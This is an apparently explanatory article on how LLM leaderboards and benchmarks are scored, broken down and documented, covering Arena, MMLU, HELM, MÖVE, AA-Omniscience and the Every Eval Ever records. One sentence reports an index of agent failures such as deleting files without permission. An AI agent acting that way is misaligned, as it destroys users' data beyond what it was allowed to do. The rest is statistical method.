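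Earlier in 2026, Arena drew a frontier for its text leaderboard using the price per million tokens instead, which misses such differences. The listed prices are consistent with an average that weights output three times as heavily as input. For instance, Claude Fable 5 costs $10 for input and $50 for output, and was listed at $40. It scored 1,506, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 1,500 and was listed at $3.50. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Fable 5 would win about 50.9% of votes between the two, at 11 times the price per token.

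Agent Arena also has separate rankings for coding, chat and office work. When Arena launched them, Claude Opus 5 at high effort was first overall and for office work, but GPT-5.6 Sol was first for coding. The older Claude Opus 4.7 was eighth overall and third for chat. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna ranked more than twenty places lower for chat than for coding. Office work made up 69% of tasks, so the overall ranking mostly reflects office work.

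### Who the voters are

Arena now offers much of what the Waterloo researchers asked for, including costs, categories and confidence intervals. In July 2026, Arena (2026) added a ranking based on factual accuracy as well as votes, and in October it added an index of agent failures such as deleting files without permission. The usual leaderboard columns still don't include waiting time or energy use.

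Four of the eight researchers also wanted to know who votes, and Arena has published very little about this. Its FAQ describes the voters as a diverse global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give the share of each. The data it releases includes requests, votes and model names, so researchers can sort the votes by the language or subject of the request. But a question about medicine could come from a doctor, a patient or someone testing the model. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately distort an arena's rankings, and Arena filters out votes from users with anomalous patterns.

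The mix of voters could easily change who wins. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and everyone else prefers A 45% of the time:

| Programmers' share of votes | A's share of wins | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 17 points |
| 20% | 48% | −14 points |

With enough votes, the margin of error would be tiny in both cases, even though the winners differ. A company whose staff are mostly not programmers would want the second result, but if half of the arena's voters were programmers, the company would see only the first.

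LMArena's free ranking program, *Arena-Rank*, computes scores and intervals from released votes, but outsiders can't use it to reweight those votes by voters' age, country or occupation without data on those traits.

Voters might object to questions about themselves, and some would give false answers. But a short optional survey of a few thousand randomly chosen voters could give Arena a rough picture of who they are, and linking the answers to votes would show whether different groups prefer different models. Arena would also have to report how many people declined to answer, since those who agreed might not be typical.

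## MMLU and HELM: results by subject and by group of people

The winner on an arena depends on the mix of voters, and the winner on a static benchmark depends in much the same way on the mix of questions. Here are two invented models with the same average:

| Subject | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 90% | 70% |
| Medicine | 80% | 80% |
| Programming | 70% | 90% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

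X is the better choice for a law firm and Y for a software company, but a leaderboard that shows only the average would show a tie. The tie depends on giving the subjects equal weight, so changing the number of questions in each subject can change the ranking. X's lead is 20 points times the difference between the weight of law and the weight of programming. If half the questions were about law and a fifth about programming, X would win by 83% to 77%.

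Real models show the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index but trails it 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that six different models led at least one of the nine tests in its Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 was first overall, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But Astra was 4 points ahead on a test of scientific research, which makes up 15% of the index. Raising that share to about a third, and shrinking the others in proportion, would put Astra first. (This is rough, because the published index scores are rounded.)

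A breakdown can also show where a gap between two models comes from. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Astra 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, so the whole gap came from the knowledge half, where Opus 5.5 scored 58% and Astra 50%.

### A range of ranks for each subject

MMLU has 57 subjects, and a table of 57 rankings would contain many differences that are only luck. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, offer a way to tell which ones are real. They begin with a rank interval for each model on each subject:

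1. For every pair of models, take the difference between their scores on each question, and test whether the average difference is clearly above or below zero.
2. Pick one model and count the rivals that are significantly better. Its best possible rank is one more than that number.
3. Count the rivals that are significantly worse. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus that number.
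4. Do the same for every other model.

If a model scores clearly below three of the 14 other models and clearly above six, its true rank could be anywhere from 4th to 9th. Both counts use Holm's correction with an error rate of 2.5%, so the interval misses the true rank at most 5% of the time. As with score intervals, this limit doesn't hold for a model chosen because it came first.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied this to 15 models on MMLU, using data in which each model had answered every question under 100 different prompts. They averaged each model's results over the prompts to get one score per question. The intervals separated the models into clear groups in high school macroeconomics but overlapped almost completely in abstract algebra. Neuhof and Benjamini call the models "statistically interchangeable" in algebra. That claim is too strong for a test of about 100 questions, but the ranking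 still isn't a sound basis for choosing a model for algebra.

They also tried the method on 45 Arena models, using a public set of about 140,000 votes. About half of the intervals matched the rank spreads from Arena's own rule, and the others were wider. GPT-4.1's range, for example, widened from 10th–19th to 9th–20th. Arena's simpler rule therefore seems a decent approximation, at least for these votes.

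### Predicting the rank on a new subject

A user's work probably falls outside MMLU's 57 subjects, so Neuhof and Benjamini combine the subject intervals into a prediction interval, a range meant to contain a model's rank on an untested subject.

A model has a best possible rank and a worst possible rank in each of the 47 subjects. At the setting used, the prediction interval runs from the 12th-lowest of the best ranks to the 12th-highest of the worst ranks, which leaves out the subjects where the model did unusually well or badly.

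If a 48th subject is the same kind of subject as the other 47, its best rank is equally likely to land in any of the 48 positions in the sorted list, so the chance that it falls below the prediction interval is at most 12 in 48, or 25%. The chance that its worst rank falls above the interval is also at most 25%. The new subject's own interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rank. These chances add up to 55%, so the prediction interval contains the true rank at least 45% of the time.

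That guarantee is weak, though in simulations with correlated and tied models the intervals exceeded it, containing the true rank 70% to 99% of the time on average. An evaluator could require a stronger guarantee, but with 47 subjects, a guarantee of about 91% would stretch the interval from the model's best possible rank on any subject to its worst, which would be too wide to be useful for most models.

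Adding subjects would not narrow the prediction interval much either. Unlike a confidence interval for an average, which shrinks as data accumulate, it also reflects how much a model's rank really varies from subject to subject. In the simulations, its width stayed about the same regardless of the number of subjects.

To check the method on MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini set aside ten subjects at random and computed prediction intervals from the other 47. Coverage on the ten was at least 45% for every model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a narrow prediction interval, while the ranks of the other models varied with the subject. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, also concludes that the variation across MMLU subjects is substantial and that people should consider it when looking for the best model.

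The weak point is the assumption that new subjects resemble the old ones. The test on ten subjects can't support that assumption, because picking them at random from the same 57 makes it true by design. MMLU's questions are mostly on academic and professional subjects, so the intervals may be a fair guide to another exam of that kind, but there is no reason to expect them to hold for drafting letters to tenants in Amsterdam.

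### Two models with the same interval

The second set of results comes from TabArena, which ranks 44 machine learning methods by Elo score across 51 spreadsheet-style datasets. One version of KNN, a very simple method that copies the answers of the most similar past cases, ranked above five other methods by Elo. The prediction intervals put every version of KNN at the bottom, because KNN did badly on nearly all the datasets. In this case, the intervals are probably a better guide than Elo for someone with a new dataset.

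Two of the best methods, CatBoost and RealMLP, had identical prediction intervals overall, but RealMLP's were narrower on datasets where the task is to predict a number, and CatBoost's were narrower on those where the task is to choose among several categories. Neuhof and Benjamini infer that RealMLP would probably beat CatBoost on a new dataset of the first kind. Narrow intervals alone don't justify this inference. Their position matters too, since a model with narrow intervals can be consistently mediocre.

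The TabArena intervals may also be too narrow. The scores for each dataset come from 9 or 30 repeated splits of the same data, and the t-test treats these scores as independent even though the splits share most of their training examples.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails when models tie

A simpler way to get rank intervals is to bootstrap the questions, rank the models on each draw, and report the range that covers 95% of the ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini tested this in simulations where they knew the true ranks:

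| Method | Coverage without ties | Coverage with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Neuhof and Benjamini's pairwise tests | 99.9% | 98.4% |

If ten models are exactly equal, any of them could fairly take any rank, so a correct interval has to include all ten ranks. One model will still come first by luck. The bootstrap resamples the results that contain this luck, so the lucky model stays near the top in most draws and might get an interval of 1st to 5th. The bootstrap version of MCB described earlier avoids this problem because it subtracts each original lead before measuring how much the leads vary.

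Exact ties are rare among real models, but near-ties are common, and an ordinary bootstrap will probably be overconfident about those too. The safer method gives wider intervals. In one simulation of 30 models with few measurements each, its intervals spanned 37% of the possible ranks, compared with 15% for the bootstrap's.

### The price of detail

Breaking a score into subjects leaves fewer questions for each one. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so its 95% interval is about 8 points either way. Over 57 such subjects, the interval for the overall score is about 1 point either way.

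Comparing two models on the same 100 questions makes smaller gaps detectable, but a gap still has to reach about 7 points to be significant if the models disagree as often as models A and B did in the Open LLM Leaderboard example. Someone who compares two equally good models on all 57 subjects, at the usual 5% error rate, should expect to find about three significant differences by chance. Holm's correction in the method above accounts for comparing many rivals within a subject but not for comparing them across many subjects, so a reader who searches the table for a model's best subject will tend to find one where luck raised its score.

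One remedy is to pull each subject score part of the way toward the model's overall score. The share of the difference to keep is

(true variance between subjects)/(true variance between subjects + SE²)

Suppose a model averages 80%, its true ability varies across subjects with a standard deviation of 5 points, and it scores 90% on one subject with a standard error of 4 points. The best estimate for that subject keeps 25/(25 + 16), or 61%, of the 10-point gap between its score and the average, which gives about 86%. With 1,000 questions in the subject, the standard error would be about 1.3 points and the estimate would stay above 89%. However, this method also pulls a score toward the average when it is high for a good reason, such as special training in medicine.

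### Tiers in a German benchmark

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tests 39 models in German on three kinds of office task and reports which models belong to a top tier for each task. It also reports on hallucination, energy use, transparency and political values. The team works at Bundesdruckerei, the German government's security printing company, and built the benchmark for public bodies. In the team's experience, these bodies often choose a model because of media coverage or its country of origin.

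The top tier contains the leader and every model whose 95% interval overlaps the leader's:

| Task | Range of scores | Typical width of the interval | Neighbours with separate intervals | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.46–0.78 | 0.015 | 7 of 38 | 1 |
| Question answering | 0.49–0.70 | 0.028 | 2 of 38 | 16 |
| Topic extraction | 0.33–0.67 | 0.037 | 1 of 38 | 7 |
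| All three | 0.43–0.70 | 0.016 | 6 of 38 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini has the highest combined score, so a single ranking would put it first, even though it shares the top tier with nine other models. In summarization, Mistral Large 3 is alone at the top, which makes it the clear choice for an office that mostly summarizes documents. An office that mostly answers questions has 16 candidates and could choose among them by energy use or transparency.

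Dalerci and colleagues say that such an office would not sacrifice any quality, which slightly overstates the case. Models with overlapping intervals can still differ in quality. Some of the 16 are probably worse than the leader, and paired tests would likely leave fewer models in the tier.

The intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of datasets. The team redraws the items within each dataset but keeps the datasets themselves, and there are only four for summarization and two for topic extraction. Mistral Large 3 is clearly the best on the four summarization datasets. A prediction interval is meant to show whether it would also win on a fifth, but four datasets are too few to estimate that well.

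The size of a tier depends heavily on how the datasets are weighted. MÖVE gives each dataset the same weight. Weighting them by their number of items instead shrank the top tier for question answering from 16 models to 4, and the one for topic extraction from 7 to 1. If one dataset has 100 items and another has 900, equal weighting makes the noisier result from the smaller dataset count for half of the score. Weighting by size makes the standard error 40% smaller, assuming the items are equally variable.

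Dalerci and colleagues kept equal weights because their own small datasets are closest to German administrative work and less likely to have appeared in models' training data. This is a sensible choice, since a German office would find a rougher measurement more useful than a precise one if it used a mixture of tasks closer to the office's work.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Breakdowns can also separate different kinds of failure. A model that doesn't know a fact can admit it or guess, and an ordinary accuracy score treats these the same. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test for Artificial Analysis that counts them separately. It asks difficult factual questions without letting the model search for the answers, and tells the model that it is better not to answer than to be wrong. Another model sorts the replies into correct (c), partly correct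 (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Then

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Two invented models, tested on 100 questions, show the difference:

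| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 20 |
| Careful model | 40 | 12 | 48 | 20% | 28 |

The model that answers more often has higher accuracy but a lower score on the index, which subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. It gives 10 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones than the other model, so it is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 56% of the benefit from a right one. That might be true for someone brainstorming quiz questions, but probably not for a pharmacist.

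Among the models tested in 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude Opus 4.1 had an accuracy of 36% and the best index score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. This is a flaw in the index, though no real model came close to refusing every question. Results also differed by field, with models from three companies leading across six domains.

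Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, second on its overall Intelligence Index in November 2026, had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. The firm doesn't give an effort level for the index score, but it was presumably also the maximum, since the rivals in the comparison ran at their top settings.

The two figures are compatible because the hallucination rate has little weight in the index. Accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. If GPT-6.2 Astra had kept the same accuracy but never given a wrong answer, its index score would have risen by only about 3 points. If it had guessed wrong every time it didn't know, its score would have dropped by about 2. The index is therefore little help to a buyer who needs a model that admits when it doesn't know.

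Even the separate hallucination rate can mislead, because it can rise when a model gives no more wrong answers than before. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong and doesn't attempt 25, for a hallucination rate of 50%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it didn't attempt, it gets 70 right and 25 wrong and doesn't attempt 5. Its hallucination rate rises to 83%, while the share of its attempted answers that are wrong falls from 33% to 26%. A leaderboard should therefore show accuracy beside the hallucination rate, or better still, all four counts.

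Rates are also hard to compare over time when the questions change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for the model before it. The firm then changed the questions before giving GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%, so the new set could explain part of this apparent step back.

A breakdown can sometimes explain a drop in an overall score. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor on the firm's index of coding agents, mostly because it scored 14 points lower on one test of answering questions about code, where it left out key facts more often. That lower score may not matter to a developer who wants an agent to fix bugs.

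### HELM and results for groups of people

A model can also work better for some people than for others. HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, made checking for this a regular part of benchmarking in 2022. Researchers at Stanford University built it to test models in scenarios such as answering questions about news articles. It covers 42 scenarios with up to seven metrics each, according to Dalerci and colleagues. The metrics are accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness to small changes such as typos, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

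To test fairness, HELM's software rewrites the test items, for instance by changing standard American English into African American English or swapping names and gendered words. A model gets credit for an item only if it succeeds on every version. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in standard English and 77 right in the dialect, but only 74 right in both. Its HELM-style score is 74, which is 6 points below its standard English score, even though its scores on the two versions differ by 3 points.

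Some of that drop might not be due to dialect, because a model may change its answer when a question is rephrased or even repeated. A fair test would compare the drop with the one caused by a neutral rewording. Automatic rewriting is also a crude imitation of how people speak. HELM partly addressed this by including real tweets, and found that models predicted text in African American English less well than text in white American English.

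Stanford's later leaderboards separate these measurements. HELM Capabilities, launched in 2025, ranks models by their average score on five tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and has no fairness column. A separate leaderboard, HELM Safety, includes a test of social stereotypes. Readers who look only at the capabilities ranking will therefore miss what made the 2022 design unusual. Dalerci and colleagues think the original HELM was less holistic than its name suggests, because most of its breadth was in language tasks.

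### The worst-served group

A common way to summarize a fairness breakdown is the worst-group score, the lowest score a model gets for any group. Here is an invented example of a city chatbot:

| Language | Share of users | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Turkish | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Arabic | 10% | 60% | 78% |
| Average over users | | 85% | 83.8% |
| Worst group | | 60% | 78% |

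R gives slightly more correct answers in total, but 40% of its answers to Arabic speakers are wrong. A city that has to serve everyone would probably choose S. The worst-group score is better for this purpose than the gap between groups, because a developer could close the gap by making the model worse in Dutch.

The worst-group score tends to be too low, which is the winner's curse in reverse. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% for each of ten groups, and each group has its own 100 questions. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 74% on average, so the model will seem less accurate for one group even though its true accuracy is the same for all of them. Adding groups lowers the expected minimum further. An evaluator could use half of the questions to find the worst group and the other half to score it, as Xu and colleagues did with winners.

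Translation also makes language gaps hard to measure. Global MMLU, which covers 42 languages, uses a mixture of machine and professional translation. If bad translation makes 5% of the questions on a four-choice test unanswerable, a model that scores 80% in English will get about 77% in the other language, even if it understands both equally well. Translated questions can also be about things that matter mainly to Americans, such as US law. KMMLU avoids both problems by taking its questions from Korean licence exams. But those questions have no English equivalent, so the difference between a model's MMLU and KMMLU scores doesn't measure its language gap.

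Most overall rankings don't account for how performance varies by language. The Intelligence Index is primarily in English, and Artificial Analysis tests multilingual performance separately. GPT-6.2 Astra's second place on the index is therefore little help to a Turkish school choosing an AI tutor.

### Who chooses the groups, and whether the gaps matter

A fairness column can only show differences between groups that somebody has defined. The City of Amsterdam's overview covers age, disability, gender and origin, while HELM's dialect test compares dialects of American English. Neither would show that a model works badly for people who write in a regional German dialect.

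People can reasonably disagree about which groups to list. Local staff know which groups use a service, but they may overlook people the service already fails. Another option is to ask the groups themselves, though they won't all want the same categories. A fixed international list would make models easier to compare but would fit most places imperfectly.

A benchmark that tests older women and disabled people separately can still miss a problem that affects older disabled women. Testing every combination of traits, however, takes many questions. Four traits with three categories each give 81 combinations, so 100 questions for each would require 8,100 questions, and each result would still be uncertain by about 8 points.

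The larger dispute is over whether a gap on a benchmark predicts harm. Critics doubt that many benchmarks measure what their names suggest. Dalerci and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks that found this problem to be widespread, and their own results are an example. They scored how favourably models write about values in the German constitution, first with a language model as a judge and then with a smaller program trained for the task. GPT-OSS 120B got 0.976 from the judge, the fourth-highest score, and 0.621 from the smaller program, close to the bottom. Small models tended to score lowest with the judge and highest with the smaller program. A leaderboard column for "values" could therefore show either pattern, depending on which tool did the scoring.

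Even when a gap is measured well, the harm it causes depends on how the model is used. If a clerk checks every answer, a 10-point gap between languages may only mean that the clerk corrects more answers in one of them. But if a model sorts 100,000 benefit applications with nobody checking, an error rate 1 point higher means 1,000 more mistakes. MÖVE and HELM test the model without the service around it, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

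This is a good reason not to treat a fairness score as a forecast, but the score is still worth reporting. A large gap between groups is an easy-to-obtain warning that a model needs a closer look before public use. The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence, because the test may have missed the affected group or task. To find out how well the scores predict harm, researchers would have to follow several models in real services, record errors and complaints by group, and compare them with the earlier benchmark gaps.

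## Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards: records of how a score was produced

In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B had two scores on MMLU: 63.7% from HELM and 48.8% from the Evaluation Harness, a free program by the nonprofit EleutherAI that Hugging Face used for its Open LLM Leaderboard. The model and the questions were the same, and the gap, which is far too large to be luck, came from the harness. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares results for eight models from both programs and from the code that MMLU's creators wrote.

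### Three ways to mark the same answer

The three programs turned a model's token probabilities into an answer in different ways:

1. The original MMLU code looked only at the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable one as the model's answer.
2. HELM had the model write its most probable next token. If that wasn't the right letter, the model got no credit.
3. EleutherAI's harness, in the version Hugging Face used, calculated the probability of each complete answer, meaning the letter and the text after it, and took the highest.

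Suppose the right answer to a question is B. The model gives B a probability of 0.25, A 0.10, and C and D less, but it gives the word "The" 0.40. The original code marks the answer correct because B is the most probable of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong because the model would write "The".

For the third method, suppose the text of answer B has a probability of 0.02 given its letter, and the text of answer A has 0.10. The complete answers then have probabilities of 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 for B and 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 for A, so the harness picks A and marks the model wrong. Long answers tend to score lower because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the log probability by the number of tokens. If answer B has 8 tokens and answer A has 3, the averages are ln(0.005)/8 = −0.66 and ln(0.010)/3 = −1.54, so the harness picks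 B and marks the model right.

The prompts differed slightly too. EleutherAI's harness left out the line naming the subject, for example. All three programs began with five solved examples, which encourage a model to reply with a letter. This is probably why HELM and the original code agree so closely:

| Model | HELM | Original code | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
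| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

No fixed correction would convert one method's scores into another's. Compared with HELM, EleutherAI's harness scored LLaMA 65B 15 points lower, Falcon-40B 4 points lower and GPT-NeoX 8 points higher. It also ranked Falcon-40B first, while the other two methods ranked it behind both LLaMA models. Hugging Face had tested every model in the same way, the usual remedy for unfair comparisons, but the method suited some models better than others. Volunteers later changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face reran the leaderboard.

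Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reran MMLU on the major models, using the same prompts for every model except Claude. It published all the prompts and answers so that readers could check the scoring themselves.

Scores reported under the same metric name can be calculated differently. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The formula is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total error and N is the length of the text. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compares a program that measures length in tokens with one that measures it in words. Llama-2-7B gets 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words, while OPT-6.7B gets 10.86 and 12.29. OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama's by tokens but only about 40% higher by words, because the two models split text into tokens differently.

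### A shared format for results

Every Eval Ever is a standard format for recording such details and a public database of results in that format. The project launched in February 2026, and the paper about it followed in June. Each record covers one run and has five blocks:

| Block | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, and whether they were the model's developer |
| Model | The model's exact name, and the company or software that ran it |
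| Settings | Temperature, maximum answer length and similar choices |
| Results | The score, the metric, whether lower is better, and any margin of error |
| Items | An optional file with the prompt, answer and score for every item |

The item-level file is the most useful block for checking a score. It also makes new analyses possible. Batzner and colleagues used it to estimate the difficulty of individual questions with the formula

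P(right answer) = 1/(1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

This works like the Bradley-Terry model, with a question in place of the second player. They found the puzzles in the Wordle Arena benchmark generally harder than the questions in GPQA-Diamond, but the comparison is rough because they fitted each benchmark separately and with different models.

The format accepts incomplete records because its designers wanted to include existing results, most of which a strict standard would have excluded. If nobody knows the temperature, the field stays empty rather than getting a default value. Both LLaMA 65B scores can therefore be in the database, each with the name of its harness. If someone submitted a third score without naming the harness, the software would accept it with a warning. The maintainers don't rule on which of two properly run tests is correct. They also never edit an accepted record.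 Instead, they add a corrected one that links to the old one, so that earlier analyses remain repeatable.

By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results from 31 formats. It lists 22,235 models, but the true number is lower because spelling variants such as "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" count as separate models.

### Why 27% and 2% can both be right

Most of these records lack basic settings. When each of the 31 formats has equal weight, 23% of rows include the temperature and 27% include the inference platform, the company whose service ran the model. When every row has equal weight, only 2% include the platform.

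The two platform figures differ because large sources rarely report the platform. If one source contributed 900 results without a platform and another 100 with one, the average share per source would be 50%, but only 10% of all results would have a platform. In the actual database, 71% of the rows come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers.

AlphaXiv can't be the whole explanation, though. Only about 2,400 rows list a platform. Even if all of them came from other sources, they would be less than 4% of the roughly 66,000 rows from those sources. Other large sources must also leave the platform out, while some of the small ones include it.

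Some of the blanks are harmless. Hugging Face, which supplied 12% of the rows, ran its leaderboard's models on its own machines, so there was no outside company to name. The format has a separate field for software that people run on their own computers. A blank also means only that a detail didn't reach the database, and it may still be in a paper's appendix.

### Repeating HELM's tests

To see whether such records help explain a mismatch, Batzner and colleagues reran 14 of HELM's benchmarks with three open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. They matched their results to the official ones item by item, using a code computed from the text of each prompt and its correct answer. The matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

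All three failures were on Entity-Matching, a benchmark about matching product listings. Both runs had drawn 1,000 product pairs from the same data with the same random seed, yet the two sets had no pair in common. A newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, had reordered the rows before the draw. The ID numbers were still the same in both sets, so anyone who matched questions by ID would have compared unrelated ones without noticing.

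On a reasoning benchmark, Pythia's official answers were all empty and scored zero. HELM's settings ended each answer at the first line break, and in the official run every answer began with one. In the new run, which used different software, the answers contained text and some earned points, so the official zeros don't measure Pythia's reasoning.

The third cause was random sampling. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, HELM asks for five answers at a temperature of 1, so two runs will differ by chance. If p is the probability that a run gets credit for an item, two runs agree with probability

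p² + (1 − p)²

because they must both succeed or both fail. With p at 0.04 for every item, that is 92.3%. The real runs agreed on 92.0% to 92.7% of scores, depending on the model, so chance could explain the disagreement. The match isn't exact evidence, since the official files kept only one of the five answers.

A few differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the team couldn't determine why. The records helped more with finding problems than with explaining them. For example, they showed that Pythia's answers were empty, but the team had to search HELM's own files and code to find out why.

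### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), also from June, presents a website that shows what is missing from a result. (The paper is separate from *EvalCards* (2025), an earlier reporting proposal.) The site combines the Every Eval Ever data with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and merges different names for the same thing. It also traces each score to its exact source. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH to a result from Artificial Analysis on MATH-500, one version of the benchmark.

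The site makes four checks:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Are the settings needed for a rerun present? |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have an entry? |
| Provenance | Did the developer or somebody else report the score? |
| Comparability | Do reports of the same result differ by more than 5%, and did their settings differ? |

The site lists the missing fields for researchers and describes the same gap to policymakers in a sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It does not give grades.

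In the team's interviews, nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy staff raised reproducibility. Sadeghi and colleagues reported no such request in their study at Waterloo, perhaps because they didn't interview any evaluators.

The site checked 50,461 results, and 96.5% lacked at least one field needed to reproduce them. For MMLU-Pro, 98% of 5,079 results lacked at least one. In 180 cases, both a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the developers' reports included 0.0% of the basic fields and the outsiders' reports included 16.6%.

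The 96.5% figure partly exaggerates the problem. For ordinary benchmarks, the check requires only the temperature and the maximum answer length. Neither setting affects the score when a harness compares the probabilities of fixed answers, because the model doesn't generate any text. The Open LLM Leaderboard scored MMLU-Pro this way and probably supplied most of those 5,079 results, so many of the missing settings would not have helped anyone repeat the test.

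The check is also too lenient in one respect, because it requires the harness only for agents. Both of LLaMA 65B's scores could therefore pass without any information that explains why they differ. The comparability check would flag that pair, but it needs at least two reports, and 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had only one reporter. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Some of those differences could be due to chance, since the threshold is the same for a benchmark of 50 items as for one of 5,000.

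### An audit of twelve papers

Papers that introduce benchmarks also often leave out details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The reports had used different scaffolds, but after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not decide which score to cite.

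Their pilot audit, from May 2026, covers eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on static ones. A single auditor read each paper and its public code and gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for up to five kinds of information:

| Kind of information | Average for 8 agent papers | Average for 4 static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, items and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness, tools and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
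| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models. AgentBench scored highest overall, at 0.70, partly because it counts five types of outcome in each of its environments. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20.

No agent paper got full marks for its harness, mainly because none identified the exact container. Some gave a tag, a label that maintainers can later move to a different container. Full marks required a digest, a code computed from the container's contents that changes whenever the contents change.

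Without the harness category, the average for agent papers would be slightly lower, at 0.36, so the category does not pull the average down, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest it does. The gap comes mostly from cost, failures and the details of the benchmark.

Several scores were hard to decide. If a second auditor changed three of the agent scores by half a point in the same direction, the average would move by only about 0.04, which would not close the gap. A bigger problem is that cost was scored inconsistently. MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing used for training, while SWE-bench got zero despite reporting some training time. Giving MBPP zero as well would lower the static average from 0.66 to 0.59.

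The audit covers only twelve papers, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Those papers introduced the benchmarks, and some are several years old. The audit doesn't cover the entries on today's leaderboards.

### Effort and secrecy

Filling in another form takes time, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not widely adopted earlier ones. The best solution is for the harness to save the record automatically. Every Eval Ever has programs that convert the logs of three popular harnesses into records, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two agent programs save a record after every run. They found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, and automatic records could largely prevent such omissions.

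A good record can also save other people from repeating the work. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. The estimate is crude because they assume that every benchmark has 1,000 short questions and leave out the extra cost of agents and long reasoning.

Accepting incomplete records makes contributing easier but gives contributors little reason to find the missing details. Leaderboard maintainers could apply some pressure by showing which kinds of information each entry includes, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose. Maintainers could do this without any AI developer's agreement.

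Commercial secrecy is a better reason for some gaps than for others. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, recommends openness by default but says evaluators should withhold some details, including dangerous technical material, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. Evaluators could share some of this privately with governments or developers.

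None of these reasons applies to a temperature setting or a harness's version number, which reveal very little about how a company built its model. A company might reasonably want to keep its scaffold's instructions secret, but it could still publish a hash of them, which is a short code computed from the text. Readers could then tell whether two runs used the same instructions without seeing them.

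### When the model behind a name changes

Even a complete record may not be enough to repeat a test on a commercial model. Developers can point a name such as "gpt-4o" to a new version without announcing it, so two papers that tested "gpt-4o" six months apart may have tested different models. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, an interview with the Open LLM Leaderboard's lead maintainer, gives this as one reason scores can change over time.

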